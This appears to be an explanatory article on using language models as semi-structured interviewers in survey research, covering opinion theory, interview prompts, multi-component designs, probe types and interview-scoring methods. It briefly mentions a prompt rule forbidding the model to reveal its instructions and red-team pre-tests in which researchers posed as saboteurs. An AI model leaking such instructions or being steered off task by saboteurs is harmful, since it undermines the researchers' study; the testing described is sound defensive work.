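# Language Models as Semi-Structured Interviewers on Contested Questions

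## Questionnaires, semi-structured interviews and what a language model adds

An AI interviewer is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, set up to ask a person questions and follow up on the answers. Researchers use it to find out what people think and, especially, why. It borrows from questionnaires, in which everyone answers the same fixed questions, and from semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer plans the topics but chooses follow-up questions during the conversation. The method is most interesting on contested questions such as immigration, surveillance cameras or the future of AI, where two people can hold the same position for unrelated reasons.

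Five terms need defining first. The examples in the table all concern whether undocumented immigrants in the United States should have a legal way to stay. All but the last are adapted from *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (2025), in which Austin, Hohe and colleagues asked people about this issue in several formats. The respondent is the person who answers.

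| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-ended item | A survey question that the respondent answers by picking from fixed options | Seven options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", on whether there should be a legal way to stay for those who meet certain requirements |
| Open text field | A survey question that the respondent answers in their own words, with no follow-up | "Why do you hold this position on this issue?" |
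| Semi-structured interview | An interview with planned topics or questions in which the follow-up questions depend on the answers | An opening question about letting undocumented immigrants stay, then up to three follow-ups that depend on the reply |
| Interview guide | The written list of topics, main questions and rules that the interviewer works from | Cover legal status; probe for specific reasons; ask one question at a time; never lead |
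| Probe | A follow-up question asking for a reason, an example, a detail or a clarification | "You said it would be unfair. Unfair to whom?" |

An interview guide is more flexible than a questionnaire. In one study of primary care clinics, *Audit and feedback and clinical practice guideline adherence*, the guide had columns for the concept, the main question and possible probes. Interviewers could change the order of the questions and ignore the printed probes. Interviewers may even skip questions, according to the handbook article *How to use and assess qualitative research methods*. An open text field lacks this flexibility, so if a respondent types "it's unfair" and moves on, nobody finds out what was unfair.

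### Why contested questions strain a questionnaire

In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) describe three hypothetical respondents who mark the same anti-immigration position on a scale. The first is thinking about housing, because her city is short of it and she recently had trouble finding an apartment. The second wants less immigration but speaks warmly of his immigrant colleagues, and reconciles the two with his own distinction between "sustainable" and "excessive" immigration. The third has little to say, and probing shows that her score reflects a norm she picked up from her family and never thought through.

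A data file would show the same number for all three people, even though a building programme might change the first person's mind and presumably wouldn't change the minds of the other two.

A questionnaire with added items on housing and family would still capture only what the researcher thought of in advance, and no researcher would have listed the second man's private distinction. Adding options can also give respondents ideas they did not have before. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) describes a Cold War experiment on whether to let communist reporters work in the United States. When interviewers asked this question first, 37% of respondents said yes. In the other half of the sample, interviewers first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters, which most people favoured, and 73% then said yes to admitting communist reporters.

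That effect was unusually large, but the problem affects other questions too. *Belief accessibility and context effects in attitude measurement* describes a telephone experiment in which researchers interviewed people twice and varied the questions just before the one of interest. Some respondents heard questions about the Vietnam War before a question about Nicaragua, while others heard questions about Cuba. The earlier questions changed answers on three of the four issues.

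Closed-ended items are still useful because they are quick and everyone gets the same wording. Wuttke and colleagues call them indispensable for measuring stance, meaning how far someone supports or opposes something. But these items work less well when a researcher also wants to know the reasons for that stance.

### Stored views and views made on the spot

Survey answers can change because respondents may have no real view on the question, even when the survey itself is sound. *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) provided strong evidence of this, using interviews that asked the same Americans the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two consecutive interviews, compared with the ten expected if everyone had answered by flipping a coin.

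Unsteady answers alone could mean that people change their minds, but Converse had stronger evidence in the pattern of the changes. People's first answers predicted their third answers just as well as their second answers did. If opinions had drifted, the second answers should have been the better predictor. Converse could find only one plausible mixture of people that would produce this pattern, in which some never change their answers and the rest answer at random. A question about government versus private business in areas like housing and electric power fitted that model almost perfectly, and the other questions fitted it somewhat less well.

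Under this model, if a share *p* of people never switch sides and everyone else picks a side by coin flip each time, the share on the same side twice is *p* + (1 − *p*)/2. Setting this to 0.65 gives *p* = 0.3, so on a typical question perhaps roughly three people in ten would have a settled view to report.

Many researchers thought this was overstated. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that people do hold stable views and that ambiguous questions obscure them. Later work along these lines averaged people's answers to several questions on the same theme, and the averages were more stable than the answers to single questions.

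Zaller and Feldman instead proposed that most people hold a mix of considerations, rather than a settled opinion or none at all. A consideration is any reason to favour one side over the other, and on most issues a person's considerations point both ways. A question calls some of these to mind, more easily those the person has thought about recently, and the person answers by averaging them. Someone who rarely thinks about the issue may base the answer on only one. Zaller also developed this account in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*.

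A person's answers can look like coin flips even when the person has reasons for them. Someone might have ten considerations about immigration, six for restricting it and four against, and answer from whichever one comes to mind. The chance of taking the same side in two interviews would then be 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. Zaller and Feldman describe a real case, a teacher who in May strongly favoured more government spending because of a crisis in the schools. A month later the teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools.

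Their main evidence came from a 1987 survey that combined closed-ended items with open questions. Interviewers asked half the respondents to say, just after answering an item, what had gone through their minds. The other half had to discuss the main ideas in the question before answering it. Depending on the issue, between 36% and 48% of the first group showed some sign of ambivalence, compared with roughly 75% of the second. Some of that gap arises because more questions give people more chances to express conflict, and the people who classified the remarks disagreed in 10% to 15% of cases. Still, a few open questions brought out mixed feelings that a closed-ended answer alone would have hidden.

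In *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) tested whether unstable answers come from the questions or from the people answering them. They averaged four economic items, which should remove much of the error that vague wording causes, and compared Americans' scores in 1972 and 1976. Among people who could correctly say which presidential candidate stood to the left of the other on all four issues, the two scores correlated at 0.88 (1 would be perfect agreement). Among those who got none right, the correlation was 0.36. Bad wording alone should not produce a gap that large. They estimate that only about 20% to 40% of US citizens hold stable views on many policy issues, which is close to the rough figure from Converse's model.

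In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) still thinks the sampling model is sound, but says his book neglected opinions that people may be unable to put into words when a survey prompts them. A person can have a firm conviction and be bad at explaining it. More questions may help them explain it, or may just lead to longer answers that are no clearer.

### Four stages of an answer

Psychologists have described the same process in finer steps. The usual version comes from a 2000 book by Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski, and Austin and colleagues summarise it as four stages. The respondent works out what the question means (comprehension), recalls relevant material (retrieval), weighs it (judgment) and turns the result into an answer (response). People can differ at each stage. Asked about immigration, one person pictures asylum seekers while another pictures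 nurses, and one recalls last night's news while another recalls a neighbour. Someone may give a single crime story as much weight as ten uneventful years of living next door to immigrants. And someone with a clear view may still tick a milder box because the interviewer seems nice.

Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988) argue in *Cognitive processes underlying context effects in attitude measurement* that earlier questions can affect all four stages. The stages are also not a strict sequence. Tourangeau's early paper on them, printed in Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues' *Background Papers*, notes that people sometimes choose an answer before the interviewer has finished the question, and that an open question changes the last stage because the respondent has to compose an answer rather than select one.

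A probe can also act on earlier stages of answering. "Which immigrants do you have in mind?" repairs comprehension, "does anything else come to mind?" prompts more retrieval, and "which of those matters most to you?" addresses judgment. This is the best theoretical case for interviewing people about contested matters, but it leaves out motive, and any probe can fail if the respondent is tired or embarrassed. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, accepts that the four-stage model neglects motivational and social sources of error.

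What a transcript records depends on which of these theories is right. If views are stored, a good interview records them in more detail. If people build them when asked, a long interview draws out more considerations than a tick-box question does, and the interviewer's questions partly set their order. The transcript then records what this person could bring to mind and connect on that day. Both probably happen, in different people, and a single transcript is not enough to tell which.

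### Depth against scale

Survey researchers have wanted detailed interviews with large numbers of people for about as long as the field has existed. Lazarsfeld (1944), in *The Controversy over Detailed Interviews*, wrote that public opinion research had from the beginning been "badgered by the problem of 'depth'". He described two rival philosophies of research, one of them committed to the depth interview, and offered to mediate between them. Eighty years later, researchers still mostly choose between detailed interviews and large samples.

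The most obvious reason is labour. *Series: Practical guidance to qualitative research* estimates that a face-to-face interview might last 30 to 90 minutes. Each one needs a skilled interviewer. The clinic study above scheduled an hour per interview and half an hour afterwards for notes and paperwork. At that rate, a thousand interviews would take one interviewer 1,500 hours, most of a working year, not counting time to analyse the transcripts. Twenty interviewers would finish sooner, but each would ask questions differently, which introduces interviewer effects, meaning differences in answers that come from who or what asks the questions.

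Qualitative researchers also keep samples small on purpose. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* (Vasileiou, Barnett and colleagues, 2018) reviews the advice on sample size. One textbook recommends no more than 50 interviews, so that researchers can manage the analysis. Many researchers rely on saturation, the point at which new interviews stop producing new themes. A study of 60 interviews reached saturation by the twelfth, but its sample was fairly uniform and its aims were narrow, so a national study of views on immigration would need more interviews.

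Even if twelve interviews can find the themes, a thousand are useful for counting how often each one comes up. A dozen conversations may reveal that some people oppose immigration because of housing, but they cannot show whether 5% or 40% of opponents give this reason, whether renters give it more often than owners, or which other ideas tend to come with it.

### What the language model does

A language model is a program that continues a text by computing how likely each possible next fragment is, picking one, adding it, and repeating the process. For an interview, researchers give the model a text containing instructions, including the interview guide, and the conversation so far, and the model continues it with the next question. The software then adds the respondent's reply to the text and runs the model again. Online questionnaires have long been able to branch, but a programmer must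 write every branch beforehand, whereas a language model can follow up on a reply that nobody foresaw. Because the model usually picks fragments partly by chance, two respondents who give identical answers may get different probes. Geiecke and Jaravel (2025), in *Conversations at Scale*, run their interviews this way with a single model. To change the topic, they rewrite the outline and leave the general rules of interviewing unchanged.

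Chatbots were conducting surveys before large language models were available. Wuttke and colleagues count a 2020 study by Ziang Xiao and colleagues among the efforts to make standardised surveys more flexible. These efforts improved the questionnaire but did not replace it. In 2023, the economists Felix Chopra and Ingar Haaland presented one of the first interviewers built on large language models. It split the work among several model agents and asked people why they don't invest in the stock market.

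Early tests comparing language models with human interviewers were very small. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues, 2024), students in a university seminar took part in five interviews with GPT-4 Turbo and six with fellow students. Sample sizes then rose quickly. Geiecke and Jaravel interviewed 422 French voters a week before the 2024 legislative election. In December 2024, Austin and colleagues recruited 2,243 Americans in six days and randomly assigned them to five groups, three of which talked to an AI interviewer. A German study of migration attitudes followed in autumn 2025 with 571 respondents. By the end of that year, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had interviewed tens of thousands of people with its own system.

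## How the model is instructed and the conversation is run

### One turn, step by step

Geiecke and Jaravel built their interviewing platform from two parts, a chat window in the respondent's browser and a language model on its provider's computers. Their July 2025 paper used the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Suppose the topic is the 2024 US presidential election. The chat opens with a question that the researchers worded in advance, asking whether the respondent intends to vote, and the respondent types "probably not, it never changes anything". The next turn runs as follows:

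1. The software adds this answer to the end of the transcript.
2. It puts the researchers' fixed instructions (the system prompt) in front of the transcript and sends the whole text to the model.
3. The model produces one message, perhaps "Can you tell me about a time when voting changed nothing?"
4. The chat window shows the message in chunks as it arrives, and the software adds it to the transcript.
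5. The respondent replies, and the software goes back to the first step.

The model keeps nothing between turns, so it can refer to an earlier remark only if the software sends that remark again. The software also resends the instructions every turn, and these can be longer than everything the respondent types. In the German migration study of autumn 2025, the shorter of two prompts was about 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), while half of the people interviewed by chat typed 222 words or fewer in the whole conversation.

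Researchers also choose a temperature, a number that sets how randomly the model picks each fragment of text. At zero, the model always picks the most likely fragment. Wuttke and colleagues used 0.8 for the typed interviews in that study.

### What the prompt contains

Geiecke and Jaravel start their prompt by giving the model the role of a professor at a leading research university who specialises in qualitative interviewing. They think this steers the model towards the relevant part of what it learned in training. In the same lines, they state the interview's purpose and forbid the model to share its instructions with the respondent.

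The outline, a very short interview guide, comes next. It gives the exact opening question and a limit of around 30 questions. Near the end, the model has to ask whether the respondent wants to discuss anything else, and then how well the interview describes their views, from 1 (poorly) to 4 (very well).

A longer block of the prompt explains how to interview. Geiecke and Jaravel condensed it from *Qualitative Literacy*, a 2022 book by Mario Small and Jessica Calarco on judging interview research, and they cite the book in the prompt because the model has some knowledge of it. The table lists the six principles, each with a question that would fit if a respondent had just typed "immigration has changed my town".

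| Principle | Instruction to the model | A fitting next question |
|---|---|---|
| Non-directive questions | Let the respondent raise the topics, follow up on unclear points, and never suggest an answer or even a broad theme | "Can you tell me more about how it has changed?" |
| Palpable evidence | Ask for events, places, people and other specifics, and avoid questions that only produce generalisations | "Can you describe a recent day when you noticed this?" |
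| Cognitive empathy | Find out how the respondent sees the world, why, and where the view came from | "What led you to connect the change with immigration?" |
| Openness to any view | Assume no particular opinion and avoid making the respondent defensive | "What has that been like for you?" |
| One question per message | Ask a single question and wait | Any one of the above, alone |
| Staying on the subject | Steer unrelated conversation back to the interview | "Coming back to your town, what else has changed?" |

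The model is not allowed to suggest themes, which avoids the kind of prompting that affects answers to questionnaires. But if a respondent never mentions housing, the model cannot bring it up, and the researcher cannot tell whether housing doesn't matter to this person or just didn't come to mind.

The principles are also in some tension. The prompt defines cognitive empathy to include checking how consistent someone's views are, but pointing out an inconsistency can easily make people defensive. The longer of the two German prompts instructs the model to ask for clarification gently and in an especially friendly way when respondents contradict themselves.

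The model can only produce text, so in the last block Geiecke and Jaravel give it codes that make the software close the chat. When the interview is over, or the respondent wants to stop, the model must reply with exactly "x7y8". If the respondent writes something legally or ethically problematic, it must reply "5j3k". The chat window scans every message for these codes, and when it finds one, it displays a prewritten closing message and ends the conversation. For interviews about meaning in life, the researchers added a code for answers that might indicate depression, with a closing message that links to government mental health resources.

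These codes let a single model run the whole interview, but the model then also controls when it ends. It can cut off a willing respondent by sending a code too early, or leave the chat open by failing to send one.

### Changing the topic

Geiecke and Jaravel tested seven topics by changing the outline. For careers, the model's task is to find the factors behind the respondent's choice of profession, and for housing, those behind where they live and whether they own or rent. For the US election, the task depends on whether the respondent intends to vote. If they don't, the model should find out why, and if they do, it should find out which candidate they favour and why.

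An outline this short takes minutes to write, but the model must choose nearly everything after the opening question. Two interviewees may discuss quite different topics, which makes it harder to count how many hold a given view.

The German team wrote a fuller guide with five main questions on migration: the respondent's general view, events or experiences that shaped it, a description of a typical person who came to Germany in the last ten years, the conduct of the political parties, and the most important measures to take. The model must cover all five, but it should follow up on anything the respondent raises before returning to the list.

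Wuttke and colleagues assembled their prompts from separate blocks so they could switch between typed and spoken interviews without changing the rest of the prompt. The block for typed interviews contains only instructions to use written German and the polite form of address. The block for spoken interviews contains instructions to pause, use fillers such as "ähm", and match the respondent's speaking pace.

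### Dividing the work among components

Other systems split the interview among several components, each with its own instructions, as Chopra and Haaland (2023) did in *Conducting Qualitative Interviews with AI*. These components may all be copies of the same language model. In MimiTalk, a 2025 system that *SparkMe* (2026) describes, one model supervises and enforces the constraints while another writes the questions.

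Single-model systems also differ in how much freedom they give the model. *SparkMe* compares two of them. One goes through the list of topics in order and asks again when an answer lacks detail. The other, from the 2024 German seminar pilot, relies only on its written guidelines to determine which topic comes next.

Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, restricted the model much more. Their system, built in Copenhagen, interviewed university students about getting academic help, and the researchers wrote every main question themselves. The guide had two sections, one about a time when the student got help and one about a time when the student needed help but didn't ask. Three components shared the remaining work:

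- A classification component answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation. It checks whether the student has an experience of the relevant kind, since otherwise the system skips the section. It also checks whether earlier answers have already dealt with the next main question.
- A reformulation component rewords a main question when earlier answers make the original wording awkward.
- A probing component writes the follow-up questions, using the student's answer and some sample probes from the guide.

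The guide also limits the number of probes for each question, allowing up to five for "How did you get help?" and one for the question about general reasons for seeking help. The researchers set the temperature to zero for classification, where randomness isn't useful, and to 0.7 for the components that write questions.

The same group turned this design into a public platform, which Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues (2026) describe in *AInterviewer*. Researchers can fill in a guide on a web page, choose a model for each component and edit the instructions. Before each main question, the published version checks whether the respondent has already answered it. Before each probe, it checks whether the respondent has refused to answer, and after each probe, whether there have been enough follow-ups.

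Researchers can have the model ask each main question word for word or allow rewording. For example, if the question is about using AI at work and the respondent has already mentioned writing tasks, the reformulation component might change it to ask which specific writing tasks the person uses AI for. The new question sounds more attentive, but it is narrower, and other respondents did not get it. A researcher who wants to compare answers across a thousand people may prefer the original wording, even if it is slightly clumsy.

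Some designs tailor the interview further. *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (2026) describes a five-module system that ran on Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, and was tested on 246 people in a study of language models in the workplace. One module estimates the respondent's expertise, and the system adjusts the difficulty of its questions to match. The estimates correlated at 0.79 with the complexity of later questions, so the adjustment worked as intended. But experts and beginners therefore get different questions, which could account for differences in their answers. The system records which answers and estimates led to each question, so a researcher can at least check for this.

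### Delay, control and comparability

The table compares three systems on what the researcher fixes in advance and how long respondents wait.

| System | What the researcher fixes | Reported wait |
|---|---|---|
| Geiecke and Jaravel: one model (GPT-4o, May 2024) | The opening question, a short outline and the style | Almost none before the first words appear |
| Chopra and Haaland: several components (GPT-4, 2023) | Broad topics, within which the system writes its own questions | Median of 6 seconds, usually 2 to 9 |
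| Guven and colleagues: three components (OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model) | All main questions and the number of probes for each | Average of 3 seconds |

Geiecke and Jaravel, who report the six-second figure, attribute such waits to the use of several components. This is probably part of the reason, since components that depend on each other's output have to run in sequence. But the Copenhagen system also had several components and took half as long, while one observer of the 2024 seminar pilot noted waits of more than five seconds with a single model, GPT-4 Turbo. The wait also depends on the model's speed and on whether the first words are shown before the rest of the message is ready. The figures measure slightly different things, because Geiecke and Jaravel describe the time until the first words appear.

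A delay of a few seconds may not matter much in typed chat, where human interviewers in the Copenhagen study took about 39 seconds to read an answer and type the next question. Timing matters more in speech: some of the German respondents who spoke with the AI interviewer complained that it replied too slowly, and others that it replied too quickly.

The stronger argument for dividing the work is control. A prompt instruction to "ask up to around 30 questions" works only if the model complies, whereas a program can count the questions and stop the interview. The Copenhagen guide permitted at most 44 questions, and that limit held. But seven of the twenty AI-led interviews reached it, whether or not the last probes were worth asking, so researchers who set generous limits should expect long interviews.

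### Where the interview goes wrong

Geiecke and Jaravel tell the model to ask one question per message, but they note that the models of the time had trouble doing so consistently. If a message asks both why someone distrusts the government and when the distrust began, the respondent may answer only one question. A reader of the transcript then cannot tell whether the respondent ignored the other question or had nothing to say about it.

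In the seminar pilot, the AI interviewer asked too few follow-ups. Wuttke and colleagues had instructed GPT-4 Turbo to probe surprising or unclear answers, and it had done this well in their internal tests, but in the actual interviews it often moved on. It accounted for 88% of all violations of this rule, and human interviewers accounted for the rest. The researchers took this as a warning that small changes to a prompt can have side effects. The pilot was tiny, so the percentage is rough, but the contrast with the internal tests is still worrying.

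The model in the pilot also praised people, although its instructions told it not to judge answers as right or wrong. It told one respondent, "Your definition of politics is quite insightful". Praise like this can teach people which sort of answer gets approval. The longer prompt in the later German study prohibits remarks such as "that is an important thought" and offers "I understand" or "thank you" as neutral replacements.

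The Copenhagen system failed more visibly. On the first day of data collection it repeated questions, and in one interview it produced long passages unrelated to the topic. Guven and colleagues discarded all four AI-led interviews from that day and revised the system before continuing. Dividing the work among components had not prevented the repetition, even though one component was meant to stop the system from asking about things the student had already covered.

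Some failures are unrelated to the model. In the German migration study, respondents had to copy an identification number from the questionnaire into the interview window. The researchers could not match the two records for about a quarter of the 1,039 people assigned to an interview, and had to exclude them from the analysis. Wuttke and colleagues recommend passing the number automatically in the web link.

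### A prompt tuned for one model

OpenAI released GPT-5 shortly before the German team of Wuttke and colleagues planned to start interviewing in September 2025. When the team tried the new model with the prompts they had developed for GPT-4o, the interviews got clearly worse. GPT-5 did not keep the conversation focused and asked so many probes that the interviews became far too long. The team went back to a November 2024 version of GPT-4o for the typed interviews.

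This comparison shows that a prompt and a model need to be tested together. An instruction to probe often might correct a model that tends to move on too soon, but it might lead to far too many questions from a model that already probes a lot. The comparison doesn't show that GPT-5 is a bad interviewer, because the team had spent time fitting the wording to GPT-4o, and a similar effort for GPT-5 might have fixed the problems. It also comes from pre-tests, without published scores.

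An interview needs a new round of tests when researchers switch to another model provider, but software can make this easy to overlook. OASIS, the *Open Agentic Survey Interview System*, is a free platform that researchers can run on their own servers. Its makers correctly advertise that switching takes a single change in the settings.

Naming the model family in a publication isn't enough either. Geiecke and Jaravel used GPT-4o, as did the German team, but their versions were dated six months apart.

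### Testing before the real interviews

The German team ran several rounds of pre-tests, some among themselves and some with paid respondents. In these tests, the spoken interviewer interrupted people who were still thinking, so the team changed the settings for detecting when a speaker has finished. In the main study, most people who spoke with the interviewer thought the timing was about right. Respondents in pilot tests also weren't always sure whether the system could hear them, so the team added a visual signal.

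Ordinary volunteers tend to cooperate, so researchers also need to test the model with uncooperative respondents. Members of the German team played respondents who gave nonsensical answers or tried to sabotage the interview. They used a checklist of undesirable behaviour to record how the model reacted, then revised the prompt based on the results. Tests like these can reveal whether the model goes off topic, gives away its instructions, argues back or keeps probing someone who plainly wants to stop. In the main study, fewer than 1% of respondents reported an offensive or inappropriate remark by the interviewer.

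Rare faults are harder to find with mock interviews. If a fault occurs in one interview out of fifty, a team that runs twenty mock interviews has about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of missing it, and it would then affect around twenty people in a study of a thousand. The team would need about 150 mock interviews to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The AInterviewer platform can automate trial interviews so that researchers don't have to act out all of them. It uses either answers that the researchers wrote in advance or artificial respondents, which are language models with an assigned background or personality. Researchers can use these trials to check the order of the questions, how well each component performs, and how the platform handles high-risk situations. Artificial respondents probably write more fluently and patiently than real ones, so a test that relies on them alone could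 miss what happens when someone gives several one-word answers in a row. Scripted answers can cover that case if researchers think to include it.

OASIS offers another kind of test, using real interviews. Its software can measure signs of flagging interest, such as slow or very short answers, and apply rules the researcher has written, such as offering a break after three flat replies. New rules start in a "shadow mode", in which the software records what it would have done but changes nothing for the respondent. The researcher can read the log before deciding whether to switch the rule on.

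### Local models and exact repetition

Tests of a prompt may not hold once the model changes, and researchers who use a company's model over the internet do not control when it changes. Guven and colleagues point out that providers can update such models without notice, add hidden instructions or withdraw them. If this happens halfway through a study, the early and late respondents have in effect talked to different interviewers.

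*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) reports interviews with two groups of people, using the same prompt but different models. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1 for the first group and switched to DeepSeek-V4 for the second because the provider had withdrawn R1. Any difference between the groups could therefore come from the people or from the change of model.

A model on the researchers' own computers avoids this problem, because its files don't change unless someone changes them. This was one reason the Copenhagen team chose OpenHermes 2.5, a version of the openly available Mistral 7B. Confidentiality and data protection law were others. With about seven billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, the model is small enough to run on modest hardware. The team published its prompts, interview guide and analysis code, and the AInterviewer platform can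 export a study's full configuration, so another group can run the same interviewer with new respondents.

Repeating the study with the same interviewer would produce different questions, because new respondents give new answers and, at a temperature of 0.7, even the same answer can lead to a different probe. Other researchers can feed an old transcript into the saved system many times to see how much the next question varies, unless the provider has withdrawn the model.

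Some open models are only partly open. The makers of OpenHermes published the data they used to adapt Mistral 7B, but Mistral 7B's original training data remain undisclosed, so outsiders cannot check them for sources of bias. Guven and colleagues also tried OLMo 7B, whose training data are public, but could not get it to interview well enough. In June 2026, Wuttke and colleagues thought that closed models still performed better overall, but that open ones had reached acceptable quality for typed interviews.

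The Copenhagen group has since begun experiments with gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model, and reports better probes and better handling of languages other than English. Repeating the original study exactly still requires the older model.

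## How the next question is chosen

Suppose an AI interviewer asks whether a town should install more surveillance cameras, and the respondent types: "I'm against it. They put some up at the station last year and it just feels wrong now. And they got rid of the night guard." The interviewer has at least five options.

| Option | A question that fits |
|---|---|
| Dig deeper | "Can you tell me about a time at the station when it felt wrong?" |
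| Clear up an ambiguity | "What do you mean by 'wrong'?" |
| Follow an unexpected theme | "What was different when the night guard was there?" |
| Move to an uncovered topic | "Who do you think should be able to watch the recordings?" |
| Stop | "Is there anything you'd like to add before we finish?" |

All five are reasonable, but they lead to different transcripts. If the interviewer moves on to the recordings, the researcher may conclude that this person worries about privacy, and never learn that they mostly miss the guard. If it asks about the guard, it has less time for the topics in the interview guide.

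Choosing the next question is hard for human interviewers too. *Harnessing the Power of AI in Qualitative Research* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research and notes that novice interviewers struggle to process an answer quickly enough to decide how far to pursue it, and that some talk too much or steer the conversation. A language model can write a follow-up within seconds, but its designers still have to decide how it chooses one.

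### Four kinds of probe

Jacobsen, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys*, compared four kinds of probe, which they took from a 2023 article by Oliver Robinson. Applied to the answer about the station, they might look like this:

- A descriptive probe asks what happened and what the person thought and felt: "Can you describe what it's like to walk through the station now?"
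- An idiographic probe asks for one specific memory: "Can you give me a recent example of when it felt wrong?"
- A clarifying probe asks about a word or phrase: "You said it feels wrong. What does that mean to you?"
- An explanatory probe asks for a cause or reason: "Why do you think it feels wrong?"

In the experiment, 64 people in the United States chatted with GPT-4o (the May 2024 version) about stress caused by technology. Each person got only one kind of probe across three conversations, which covered their experiences, what they would want from technology, and a phone feature that silences notifications. The researchers rated the replies for relevance, specificity and clarity, and used the rarity of the words to estimate how informative the replies were.

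Idiographic probes did best overall and explanatory ("why") probes did worst. Replies to explanatory probes were less specific than replies to descriptive or idiographic ones, and less relevant than replies to idiographic or clarifying ones. On a seven-point scale, people rated the explanatory chatbot 6.3 for repetitiveness and the clarifying one 4.6. The four kinds of probe did not differ significantly in overall informativeness.

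This result may be less discouraging than it looks for research on contested questions, where people's reasons matter most. The specificity rating favours examples almost by definition, because a reply got the top score only if it included a detailed example, which is what an idiographic probe asks for. "Because nobody knows who is watching" is a good reason to oppose cameras, but it would have scored lower. The people who got "why" questions also sent more messages, about 12 on average in the first conversation against fewer than 8 for idiographic probes, so longer chats may explain part of the repetitiveness.

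A competent interviewer would not ask "why" twelve times in a row. Jacobsen and colleagues suggest that future systems mix the probes, for example by opening a topic with a descriptive probe, then clarifying what the person said, and only then asking for explanations. They did not test this.

### Leaving the choice to the model

The simplest method is to describe good interviewing in the prompt and let the model pick each question. Results have been mixed. In the 2024 seminar pilot, for instance, GPT-4 Turbo often moved on too soon despite instructions to probe.

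The method worked better in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) questioned people for five minutes and then predicted their judgments on new cases. The topics were which articles someone would like to read, which email addresses a website should accept, and when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. Depending on the group, GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up cases for people to judge. Other participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. In total, 388 people took part.

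GPT-4's questions led to better predictions than the paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten on a measure that also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraphs on every topic, although the difference on stealing a loaf of bread may have been due to chance. Participants also said the questions raised considerations they had not anticipated. One person, asked about stealing bread from a large corporation, replied that stealing would be fine to feed a family but not to get back at the company. Made-up cases such as "What if the system deleted all recordings after a day?" could draw out similar distinctions about cameras.

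The study measured how well GPT-4 predicted people's verdicts, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 understood their reasons. GPT-4 also chose its questions without explicitly calculating what was still uncertain. Li and colleagues left that calculation to future work.

### Keeping a list of gaps

A slot-filling interviewer works from a list of labelled blanks, called slots, such as "current job" or "plans for the future". After each answer, it fills in what it has learned and asks about a slot that is still empty. A fixed list can't cover topics its designers didn't foresee, so *A Career Interview Dialogue System Using Large Language Model-Based Dynamic Slot Generation* (Hashimoto, Nakano and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to add slots during the conversation.

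*A Dialogue System for Semi-Structured Interviews by LLMs* (Hasegawa, Hua and colleagues, 2025) extends this system so that new slots carry over from one interview to the next. Its interviewer, which ran on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, conducts career interviews with nurses. It starts with two slots, one for the current job and one for concerns and dissatisfactions. After each answer, separate modules fill in slots, add a new one, decide whether to end the interview, and write a question about an empty slot.

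The researchers tested it on four nurses played by a language model, each with ten attributes to discover. The interviewer found 4, 6, 8 and then all 10 attributes when slots carried over, but 4, 4, 5 and 4 when it started each interview afresh.

The improvement is less impressive than it looks. The researchers had put eight of the ten attributes on a prepared list of 50 topics, and some of the new slots came from that list, so adding slots was likely to match more attributes. The interviewer also added 39 slots that matched none of the attributes, including favourite snacks and horse riding. It asked the fourth nurse about stock investments, and the nurse answered "I don't know".

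For the camera interview, the slots might be the person's stance, their own experience with cameras, their main objection, and their view on who may watch the recordings. The list makes interviews easier to compare and shows the researcher what is missing. But a slot can be full while the researcher still knows very little about that topic. If "main objection" contains "feels wrong", the software will treat the slot as filled and won't ask a follow-up question, unless someone has defined how good an answer must be to count.

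### Scoring the whole interview

*SparkMe* turns the interviewer's competing aims into a formula. The system it describes, also called SparkMe, works from an interview guide with broad topics, each divided into subtopics. The value of an interview, its utility, is

*U*(*Q*, *R*, *S*) = *α* · *C*(*R* | *Q*, *S*) − *β* · *L*(*Q*) + *γ* · *E*(*R* | *Q*)

Here *Q* stands for the questions, *R* for the responses and *S* for the planned subtopics. The other terms are as follows:

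- *C*, coverage, gives each planned subtopic a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the responses deal with it, and adds up the scores.
- *E* does the same for emergent subtopics, which the respondent brings up and which belong to the guide's topics but don't appear in the guide.
- *L* is the cost of the questions, which grows with the length of the interview.
- The weights *α*, *β* and *γ* are positive numbers that the researcher chooses.

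The test interviews were about AI at work and had 10 topics and 48 subtopics. To score them, the researchers set *α* to 1/48, *β* to 1/72 and *γ* to 1/24, with no penalty for the first ten questions. An emergent subtopic therefore raised the score twice as much as a planned one. After the tenth question, each further question lowered the score unless it added at least two thirds of a planned subtopic or one third of an emergent one.

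With these weights and a guide that doesn't mention guards, asking about the night guard could be worth up to twice as much as asking about the recordings. A researcher who cares more about comparable answers could lower *γ*.

SparkMe can't compute a question's utility in advance, because it depends on the person's reply, so it estimates the utility from simulated conversations. Every two turns, a planning component writes three possible continuations of the interview, each three questions long, with a language model making up the respondent's answers. It estimates how much each continuation would add to the utility, giving all three terms equal weight, and recommends the best one. A second component keeps notes and assesses coverage. A third, which talks to the respondent, receives the recommendation and general instructions to probe for depth, explore emergent subtopics or move on, but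 uses its own judgment to write the question.

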